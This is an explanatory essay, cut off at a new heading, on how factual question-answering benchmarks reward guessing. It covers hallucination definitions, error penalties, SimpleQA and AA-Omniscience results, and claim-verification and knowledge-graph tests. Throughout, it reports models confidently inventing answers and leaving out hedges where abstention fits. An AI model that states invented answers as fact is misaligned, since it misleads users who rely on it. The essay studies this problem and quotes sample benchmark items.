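# Why factual question-answering benchmarks miss hallucination, and what claim verification and knowledge-graph tasks test instead

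## What hallucination is, and three ways to test for it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers tend to read well whether or not they are right. A *hallucination* is a plausible statement by such a model that is false, or that the model's sources do not support. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Asked what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT gave a name that sounds like a statistical method, Claude gave one that sounds like an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

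Researchers track hallucination with *benchmarks*, which are sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. In *factual question answering* (factual QA), the items are short questions with one accepted answer each, and the model usually has no documents to consult. *Accuracy* is the share of all items that the model answers correctly.

Whether we can learn anything about hallucination from such a score depends on what the word means, and the field has never agreed on a definition. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of definitions across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage, and an audit of 103 publications on language processing that found the word's meaning drifting.

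### Four senses that come apart

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine-translation research of 2019, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage in a summary that the document does not support, even a factually correct one. As models grew more capable, it also came to mean a false statement about the world. All of these uses are still current, so the word can now mean a false statement, one that its source contradicts, one that its source does not support, or a confident guess.

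A claim can be false even when the model was given no source text to contradict. For example, a model that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is wrong, because Jon Fosse won it.

Contradicting a source is a different failing, and even a true statement can do it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is true but contradicts the only source it was given. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, while someone who works on open-ended question answering might not. Conversely, if a newspaper misprints a company's revenue and a model's summary of the article repeats the misprint, the summary is faithful to the article but false.

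A source may also neither support nor contradict a claim. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built the SciFact dataset from 1,409 scientific claims and a collection of paper abstracts. One claim is that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of homocysteine, an amino acid. This is true. The review *Homocysteine, Nutrition, and Gut Microbiota* names dietary lack of vitamin B12, vitamin B6 and folate as the predominant causes of high homocysteine. Yet in a public copy of SciFact's claims file, the entry lists two cited abstracts and no evidence from either. SciFact also contains the opposite claim, that B12 deficiency *lowers* homocysteine, with the same two abstracts and no evidence, so those abstracts give no basis for telling the true claim from the false one.

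A model can also guess confidently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. If one of the dates had been correct, it would still have been as unfounded as the others. The guessing is visible here because the three dates differ, but a single date would not have revealed it. Falsehood, contradiction and lack of support all depend on how a sentence compares with something else, while guessing depends on how the sentence was produced, which the sentence itself may not show.

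Liu and colleagues try to bring the senses under one definition. Whoever designs a test must first fix a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world) and a policy $P$ that settles which source wins when two conflict. A truth function $T_{W,P}$ then marks each claim $c$ in the model's output as true, false or unknown, given the input $x$. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$, the output hallucinates exactly when

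$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \ \text{ such that } \ T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

This definition handles the Sherlock Holmes case. The reply is a hallucination only if the policy ranks the passage above the real world. But the definition unifies less than its title suggests. The B12 claim comes out as "unknown" when checked against its two abstracts, and Liu and colleagues say that a claim nobody can evaluate should not automatically count as a hallucination. The summarization researchers did count such claims. A test designer can also count them by ruling that the source is complete, so that whatever it omits is false, but that is a strange rule for a 250-word abstract. The definition also lets a lucky guess pass as true.

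Other papers define hallucination by the model's training data. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, counts a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, while *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does not count a false statement as one if it is consistent with that data. The choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes.

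The most important distinction for testing is between *factuality*, whether a statement agrees with the world, and *grounding*, whether it is based on an identified source that supports it. A misprinted revenue figure copied from a source is grounded but false, while a lucky guess at someone's birthday can be correct without any source behind it.

### Where an answer comes from

Training adjusts a model's numerical settings, its *weights*, to fit a very large body of text. Whatever the model can then state without looking anything up is its *parametric knowledge*, which is more reliable for facts the text repeats often. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, which appear often in training text. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, they prove a rough lower bound in a simplified setting. After its first round of training,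 a model should hallucinate at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can lower this rate, for instance by teaching the model to decline to answer.

Parametric knowledge also comes without a source. A user can ask for one, but a model that can't look anything up will generate the reference from the same weights as the answer.

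The usual remedy is *retrieval*, in which a system fetches documents or records and gives them to the model before it answers. This makes grounding possible but does not guarantee it. In another of the invented cases from Liu and colleagues, a user describes Freedonia as a place on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The system retrieves an article explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model still answers "Freedstadt", so its answer is not grounded in the article it was given.

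An *agent* is a language model that takes several steps, rather than making a single fetch, and calls tools along the way. For example, it might search the literature, query a database, and then search again based on what the query returned.

Some of those databases are *knowledge graphs*, which store entities (a protein, a disease, a drug) joined by named relations. One fact in such a graph is a *triple*: an entity, a relation and a second entity. A program can look up a triple exactly, with no prose to interpret, but somebody or something had to squeeze the prose into that shape first. *MetaBench* (2025), a benchmark for the study of the body's small molecules, shows what can go missing. It takes a sentence saying that a *deficiency* in vitamin A can manifest as afflictions of the nervous system, and the triple it extracts is

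(Vitamin A, has_disease, Nervous system disorders).

This triple leaves out the deficiency, so an answer that follows it faithfully would be grounded and still mislead the reader.

### One fact, three tests

Folate is a form of vitamin B9. The body needs it, together with vitamins B12 and B6, to process homocysteine, so homocysteine builds up in the blood when folate is low. According to *The Shuttling of Methyl Groups Between Folate and Choline Pathways*, clinicians routinely diagnose folate deficiency from the levels of homocysteine and folate in the blood.

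A tester can test a model on this fact in three forms. The claim in the middle column comes from SciFact, while the question on the left and the graph on the right are illustrations.

| | Short question | Claim to judge | Triple to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model gets | "Which amino acid builds up in the blood of people who lack folate?" | "A deficiency of folate increases blood levels of homocysteine", plus abstracts to read or search | "Which vitamin deficiencies raise blood homocysteine?", plus tools for querying a graph that holds (folate deficiency, raises, blood homocysteine) |
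| What it must return | One word | A verdict: support, refute, or not enough information (NEI). Stricter versions also require the sentences that justify it | A set of entities |
| What the grader sees | The word, next to the accepted answer | The verdict, and the sentences where the test requires them, next to experts' annotations | The set, next to the entities recorded in the graph |

The short question needs careful wording because its format allows only one answer. "Which vitamin deficiency raises homocysteine?" fails because folate, B12 and B6 are all correct. The question works if it gives the deficiency and the answer is the amino acid. A random guess would seldom produce "homocysteine", but models rarely guess at random. A model trained on many texts that mention the two terms together can answer from that association and earn the full point, even if it has not learned whether the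 deficiency raises or lowers homocysteine. If the question is instead whether homocysteine goes up or down, a random guess is right half the time. Under either wording, "I don't know" earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer.

In the claim test, the model judges a claim against a text it is given. Wadden and colleagues note that determining whether a scientific claim is true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts, so SciFact's labels record only how a claim relates to a particular abstract. For the folate claim, the annotators found a supporting sentence in one of the two abstracts that contained no evidence on B12.

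How accurate a model can be by guessing verdicts depends on the mix of labels. SciFact's test portion has 100 claims of each label, so giving every claim the same verdict would get a third of them right. *BioKGBench* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) merges SciFact with a second dataset, and 65.2% of the resulting claims, including the folate claim, are labeled "support". A program that always answered "support" would be about 65% accurate without reading any abstracts, and a model that remembers the biochemistry could do better, also without reading them.

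Guessing is less likely to succeed when the model must also pick the sentences that justify its verdict. SciFact's stricter score for abstracts gives credit only if the verdict is right and the model's choice of at most three sentences contains a complete justification. If only one sentence in a ten-sentence abstract justifies the verdict, three sentences picked at random would include it 30% of the time.

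For the graph, the usual grade is an *F1 score*, which Lin and colleagues also use. It combines *precision* $p$, the share of returned entities that are correct, with *recall* $r$, the share of correct entities that the model returned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

Suppose the graph records all three deficiencies as causes. A model that returns only folate deficiency has $p = 1$ and $r = 1/3$, so it scores 0.5. Answers are scored against the graph, which may be incomplete. If its builders left out B6, a model that returns all three deficiencies has $p = 2/3$ and $r = 1$, so it scores 0.8 instead of 1 because a true answer is missing from the graph.

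Guessing helps little when the answer is a set drawn from a large graph. But a model could name folate, B12 and B6 from memory, without querying the graph, and still get full marks, since F1 depends only on the set it returns. It would probably struggle much more to do this with one of the questions Lin and colleagues actually use, which asks what proteins the protein "O94842" acts on.

There are two arguments against using factual QA to test for hallucination, and they need separate evidence. First, accuracy scores don't distinguish guessing from knowledge. A lucky guess gets the same credit as a known answer, and an honest "I don't know" gets the same zero as a falsehood, so a model can rank higher while stating more falsehoods. Second, a correct answer doesn't show whether any source supports it. Even if a model never guessed, a grader who saw only the word "homocysteine" couldn't tell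 whether the answer had a source.

Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that tests of biomedical agents should move from factual QA to work with the literature, namely judging claims against papers and querying a knowledge graph. They objected that existing medical benchmarks rely on knowledge already stored in models' weights, and that multiple-choice questions about papers can't separate understanding from memorized patterns. These objections are reasonable, but a program that reads nothing would score about 65% on their own claim set, so moving to the literature does not by itself eliminate guessing.

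## How accuracy scores reward guessing, and what penalties for wrong answers change

Suppose two models take the same test of 100 factual questions. Both answer 50 correctly without guessing. On the other 50, one model guesses and gets 5 right, while the other answers "I don't know" each time. The guesser ranks higher, with 55% accuracy to the abstainer's 50%, even though it made 45 false statements and the abstainer made none.

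If the same answers are rescored with one point taken off for each wrong answer, the guesser drops to 55 − 45 = 10 and the abstainer stays at 50.

In a 2026 *Nature* article built on this reversal, Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate (here, state falsehoods) partly because developers select and tune them using accuracy scores. Under accuracy scoring, *abstention*, a reply such as "I don't know", gets zero points, the same as a wrong answer.

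### When a guess pays

If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth $p$ points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. If one of a finite number of candidates must be correct, at least one has a nonzero chance of being right, and giving that one scores higher on average than abstaining. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing still scores a quarter of a point on average.

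An *error penalty* of $L$ points for each wrong answer puts a price on the guess. It now earns 1 with probability $p$ and loses $L$ with probability $1-p$, so the model should guess only if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With no penalty, the threshold is 0. A penalty of 1 raises it to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. In the example above, 10% of the guesses were correct, and $L/(1+L)$ equals 10% when $L$ is 1/9. At that penalty, the guesser's 45 errors subtract 5 points, which cancels the 5 it gained. With any larger penalty, the abstainer scores higher.

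Examiners can get the same effect as a penalty of $L$ points without negative marks by giving $t = L/(1+L)$ of a point for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. The two schemes differ only in scale, so the best choice between answering and abstaining is the same under both. A penalty of 3 points is equivalent to 75% credit for "I don't know".

Choosing the size of the penalty $L$ is harder, because some wrong answers do more harm than others. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little damage, but a made-up weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" with a penalty of 1 for every question, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues think this threshold is arguably better than the usual 0% but wrong for many situations.

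The proposed *open rubric* states the scoring in the question itself. The prompt might say that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess. Error penalties are an old idea, but graders have usually applied them without stating them in the prompt. When the prompt states the penalty, the model can adjust to it, as a student does in an exam with negative marking.

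### Why models have so much to guess about

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on hallucination based on the share of facts that appear only once in training. The proof uses an estimator from Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a large sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. It treats each birthday missing from the training data as if it were drawn at random after training, which doesn't change the result because the model had no information about that birthday. The model has learned that a date tends to follow the words "was born on", so it produces one, with about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Under accuracy scoring, even that small chance gives guessing a higher expected score than not answering.

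Many techniques reduce such false statements afterwards. But on this account, developers have a reason to drop any technique that lowers the headline score.

### The same questions under different scores

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI published SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president. A second language model compares each response with the accepted answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. These grades separate guessing from abstaining, but that information is lost when a developer reports only the share of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues note that developers often do this, contrary to the intentions of the benchmark's creators.

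Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, first with the plain question and then with an instruction that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
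| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses $L$ points, GPT-5-mini scores $16.0 - 20.8L$ and o4-mini scores $20.6 - 76.8L$. The scores are equal at $L \approx 0.08$, so a penalty of more than about a twelfth of a point puts GPT-5-mini ahead. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini scores −56.2.

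The last two rows show where the difference came from. When both models guess, their results are almost the same, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, of which about 6 were correct answers, so roughly one in eleven of its extra guesses was right. GPT-5-mini did not know much more than o4-mini, but it had mostly declined to answer the questions it was likely to get wrong, which lowered its accuracy score.

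There are ways to combine the three grades without choosing a penalty, but they have thresholds of their own. One is the share of *attempted* questions that a model gets right, which is 43% for GPT-5-mini and 21% for o4-mini on the plain questions. A model can push this to 100% by answering a single question it is sure of. SimpleQA's F-score guards against that by taking the harmonic mean of this share and overall accuracy. If a model attempts $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $c$ right, the formula simplifies to

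$$F = \frac{2c}{N + A}.$$

One more attempt raises $F$ on average if its chance of success is above $c/(N+A)$, which is $F/2$. A model with an F-score of 90% therefore improves its expected score by guessing when its chance of being right is above 45%, while a model with an F-score of 20% needs only a chance above 10%. This threshold is never higher than 50%, and the F-score encourages guessing most in the models with the lowest scores.

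### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

A single benchmark with bad incentives would matter little if the others had good ones, so in 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations from four leaderboards. Nine give no credit, or almost none, for saying "I don't know". MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two multiple-choice tests, don't offer it as an option. SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, gives an admission of uncertainty the same score as a failed patch.

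The tenth is WildBench, where a language model scores replies to real users' chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6. So even here, a reply that invents an answer can score higher than one that admits ignorance.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, also reports *calibration error*, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination. If a model reports 0% confidence in every answer, its calibration error is zero when all the answers are wrong and as high as possible when they are all right.

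Ten benchmarks are a small sample of what exists. HELM, the collection behind one of the four leaderboards, contains hundreds of evaluations, and in some of them "I don't know" is the correct answer. The article's case depends on the claim that specialised hallucination tests have little influence on developers, because developers report the popular benchmarks when they release a model. This is plausible, but the survey documents how the tests are graded, not how developers respond to them.

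### A fix that accuracy would reject

The article's main experiment tested whether a developer who looked at the scores would adopt a consistency check, a simple technique for reducing false answers. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all of SimpleQA. With the check, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. A model that is making up a birthday will probably make up a different one the second time.

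The table gives each score without the check and then with it. Subtracting the score at penalty 1 from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

| | Accuracy, plain question | Share wrong, plain question | Score at penalty 1, plain question | Accuracy, told to guess | Score at penalty 1, told the scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
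| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.47 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, because it removed some correct first answers when the second answer disagreed. A developer who cared only about accuracy would not use the check.

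With a penalty of 1, the check helps every model, even one that isn't told about the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to make the check worth adopting. With an open rubric, the check also no longer lowers scores at zero penalty. Gemini 3 Pro goes from 0.71 to 0.73 instead of falling to 0.61.

In that last comparison, however, the gain from 0.71 to 0.73 comes from a different procedure than the loss from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt told the model to guess, abstaining made no sense, so the experimenters changed the check. The model still produced two answers, but it picked the better one and never abstained. The result still supports a modest version of the claim. Once the instructions make clear whether a guess is welcome, a developer can use a second answer to guess better in one case and to abstain in the other. The result doesn't show that a model can abstain without lowering its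 accuracy score, which the proof above rules out.

In the same experiment, stating the penalty without any check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46. It trailed GPT-5 by 12 points on the plain questions but by only 4 when both models guessed, so most of the gap came from a difference in willingness to guess.

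But the models did not adjust enough. Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9, and without the check all four models scored below zero at both. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher, at exactly zero. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that the model got fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted right, although its instructions were to answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be correct. Stating the penalty can't fix this by itself, because a model that overestimates its accuracy will still guess when it shouldn't.

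### AA-Omniscience: a benchmark with the penalty built in

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run a factual QA benchmark with a penalty for wrong answers since November 2025. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The system then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous, too easy, or answerable only with a particular document at hand. For instance, it removed a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

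The models get no documents or tools. The prompt states that if a model doesn't know the answer, saying so is better than getting it wrong. This is part of an open rubric, because the prompt gives the order of the outcomes but not the size of the penalty.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain without checking a source counts as not attempted. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the two main measures are

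$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

The net score is the penalty scheme with $L = 1$, following a suggestion from SimpleQA's designers. The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one.

At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused to answer any question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

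#### The results of November 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that models had come to answer too easily, removed the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Because the company selects difficult questions, the error rates will overstate how often the same models are wrong in everyday use.

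As of 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 68%, with a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so 68 − 46 = 22% of its answers were wrong. The remaining 10% were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate is then

$$\frac{22}{100 - 68} = \frac{22}{32} \approx 69\%.$$

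Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%. About one in five of the model's responses was wrong, but a reader who saw only "hallucination rate: 69%" might conclude that most of what it states is false. The rate is high because the model answered so many questions correctly that only 32 of every 100 remain in the denominator, and it gave wrong answers to 22 of those.

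An older result shows the effect of the denominator. On the original questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It answered 26% of the other 84% of questions wrongly, which is also about 22% of all questions. The same share of wrong answers can therefore give a hallucination rate of 26% or 69%, depending on how many questions the model gets right. The two models faced different questions, so these figures don't show which is better.

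Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, which means it is very unlikely to give a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. But it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its net score is below the top three, the lowest of which is 46, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate and at least 50% accuracy would score higher than that. A low hallucination rate doesn't require high accuracy, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

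Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Together, these imply an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers on roughly 5% of the questions. Claude Fable 5.1 got about 9 more questions in every 100 right than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy and lower on net score. These two models, from late 2026, show the same pattern as the invented example at the start of the section.

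Which of the two is better depends on how much an error matters. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.54, so Fable 5.1 leads below that and Gemini 4 Carbon leads above it. Jackson and colleagues had suggested that a future version might reduce the penalty to 0.5. At that value, the scores would be about 57 and 56, too close to rank the two from rounded figures. A penalty stops a benchmark from rewarding every guess, but its size may also determine which model ranks first.

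#### What happens when the two measures meet

Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Admitting ignorance therefore now earns some credit in a general ranking, as Kalai and colleagues had wanted.

At Fable 5.1's rates, 100 questions would yield 68 correct answers, 22 wrong answers and 10 that are neither. Its contribution to the index is $10 \times 0.68 + 5 \times (1 - 22/32) \approx 8.36$ points out of 15. If an improved version answered one more question correctly instead of abstaining, and nothing else changed, its accuracy would rise to 69%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 22/32 to 22/31, because the denominator shrinks. Its contribution would fall to 8.35, so the model would score slightly lower despite giving one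 more correct answer and no more wrong ones. The net score doesn't have this problem, because its denominator is always the full set of questions.

### Whether the wording gives a guess away

Instead of abstaining, an unsure model could guess and mark the guess with a *hedge*, such as "I think" or "it might be". If wrong answers usually came with hedges, users could discount them, and the false statements that accuracy doesn't penalize would do less harm.

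In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens when no one asks for it. They gave 142 factual questions to five models with public weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked each question both in full and with its main subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then graded the answers and coded their wording.

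The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, a difference too small to be much use. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a user who trusted every unhedged answer would still often be misled. If someone picked one wrong and one right answer at random and guessed that the less certain wording belonged to the wrong one, tossing a coin for ties, they would be correct 56% of the time.

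The incomplete questions are the clearest test of guessing, because a model has to assume what the question is about to answer it. The models answered about two-thirds of them and asked for clarification or declined on the rest. The error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39% to 52%, while the share of wrong answers that included a hedge rose only from 22% to 27%, a difference that could be chance. The models mentioned the missing context or stated what they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers.

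The 75.3% figure needs some care. The study sorted wording into three levels, and the middle one included both plain statements of fact and answers containing "likely" or "generally". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". Most of the errors were therefore plain statements, and a few of those counted as "unhedged" contained a weak hedge. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged qualifications. About half of the prompts were deliberately incomplete, and 14 questions referred to answer options that the models never saw. None of the five models was a leading commercial system. The study is decent evidence that wording is a poor warning of error in models of this kind, but the exact percentage shouldn't be applied to other models.

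Sadi and colleagues say that accuracy-only testing would be expected to produce this behaviour. That explanation is fair, but their experiment didn't vary the models' training or scoring, so it doesn't rule out others. For example, a model might leave out hedges because the texts it learned from state facts plainly.

Even people who study the habit of treating "I don't know" as a failure can evidently fall into it easily. In the first round of grading, both researchers marked many requests for clarification as incorrect answers, though their own rules classed them as abstentions. The usual check on graders' consistency didn't reveal the problem because the two agreed so closely. They later reclassified 247 responses.

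Hedged guesses are also awkward to score. In an example from the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a model is asked who proposed a famous thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could be Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, and the instructions count the reply as not attempted. Under the rules in *Wrong with Confidence*, a reply that commits to one or more candidates is graded on its content. Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstained is a deliberate simplification, and that a better test would handle answers such as "I would guess...".

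### Is the question format to blame?

A defender of factual QA could reply that the problem lies in the scoring rather than the questions. A benchmark can use short questions with one accepted answer without scoring both errors and abstentions as zero. If errors score lower than abstentions, the same questions can distinguish a model that abstains when unsure from one that guesses.

This objection is largely right about guessing. On the same 4,326 SimpleQA questions, o4-mini ranks ahead of GPT-5-mini by accuracy but far behind it when each wrong answer loses a point. AA-Omniscience is also factual QA, and its net score ranks the model with about 5% wrong answers above the one with 22%. Most of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed test skills other than factual recall, such as mathematics or programming, and they also reward guessing. Replacing factual QA with a different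 kind of task would therefore still reward guessing if the new task counted only correct answers.

It is less clear how much the models themselves would improve under better scoring. Kalai and colleagues show that developers who judge models by accuracy have a reason to reject a useful technique, and that other scores remove that reason. They don't show that developers would build more truthful models if the leaderboards changed. The negative scores at high penalties also suggest that some errors come from misjudged confidence. A scoring rule can't correct that directly, although it would give developers a motive to work on it.

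The paper also acknowledges that users rarely state a penalty. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could follow every stated rubric perfectly and still guess freely when the prompt contains none, as in nearly all real use.

In their own data, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini gave wrong answers to 77% and 79% of the questions when instructed to guess, so that test hardly distinguishes them. Without any instruction, they gave wrong answers to 21% and 77%. Only the second comparison describes what a user would see. An open rubric measures whether a model *can* hold back when told to, while a plain question with a penalty applied afterwards measures whether it does so unprompted. A benchmark needs both, but the plain-question test requires somebody to decide how much an error matters to a user who hasn't said. Kalai and colleagues suggest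 choosing the penalty to fit the context of each question, so that the test would also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, though they admit that assessing different harms is hard.

A penalty for wrong answers also doesn't change the score for correct guesses, which earn a full point like any other correct answer. It discourages guessing only when the model's confidence is below the threshold, and above that the model is still supposed to guess.

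## What a correct short answer does not show

Even with an error penalty that stopped models from answering when they were unsure, factual QA would measure only how much a model knows and how well it recognises the limits of its knowledge. It wouldn't show where an answer came from, what the model does when a document contradicts its memory, or whether the rest of a long reply is true.

### Three systems, one answer

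One of the sample questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) is about a drug with the identifier DB11978 in a public database of medicines. The question is in which month of 2017 the European Medicines Agency granted the drug orphan status, a designation for treatments of rare diseases. The accepted answer is October.

Three systems could all answer "October". One reproduces the month from its training text, one has just retrieved it from the agency's records, and one picked a month at random. A penalty for wrong answers would discourage guessing, but a correct guess would still earn full credit.

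The grader sees only the word "October", which all three processes can produce, but the difference between them may matter to a user. The system that read the record can show it to the user. The system that relied on memory can't, and if the agency later corrects the date, its answer won't reflect the change. The system that guessed will probably be wrong about the next drug.

A defender of factual QA could reply that the grader should ask again, as Kalai and colleagues did in their consistency check. Some newer tests also repeat questions. Google's Humanity's First Exam checks whether models answer simple questions consistently across retries and slight changes of wording, according to Levytam (2026) in *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*. Kelly (2026) reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that it has 544 prompts. In *Wrong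 on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks.

Asking the same question several times exposes a random guess, but not an unfounded answer that the model gives every time. It also doesn't distinguish a system that relies on memory from one that reads the record, because both would keep answering "October". To tell them apart, a tester has to change the source, which isn't possible in a test without documents. If the tester edits the record to say "March" and gives it to both systems, only the one that relies on the record will change its answer.

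### When a true answer is good enough

Someone who asks for a month wants the right month. If October is right, why should it matter how the system got there?

Some users don't need a source for a short answer. A person solving a crossword loses little if the answer is wrong, and a programmer who asks for a command can run it to see whether it works. A source also adds little for facts that rarely change and appear often in training text, such as the capitals of countries, if the model gets nearly all of them right.

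But the objection assumes that the user already knows the answer is true. In practice, the user knows only that it came from a system that is right some of the time. On the FACTS questions that test memory, the most accurate model in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro, correctly answered 77.6% of the questions it attempted. Those questions were deliberately hard, so everyday error rates may be lower. Still, users need a source to check which answers to trust, and if the system doesn't provide one, they have to find it themselves.

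Some people also have to justify the information they pass on. A journalist can't defend a published figure by saying that a chatbot produced it and it happened to be right, and a doctor who changes a dose needs to know which guideline supports the change.

A source matters most for facts that change over time or differ from place to place. Full Fact found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and giving rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Such answers may once have been true, or may be true elsewhere. A dated source that names the place it covers would let the user notice the mismatch.

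Writers of factual QA questions tend to avoid facts that change over time. For their memory questions, Cheng and colleagues accepted only facts that are static or tied to a stated date. For their search questions, three people had to agree that the answer was unlikely to change within five years. These rules keep the answer key from going out of date, but they also concentrate the test on facts for which a source matters least.

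### When a document contradicts memory

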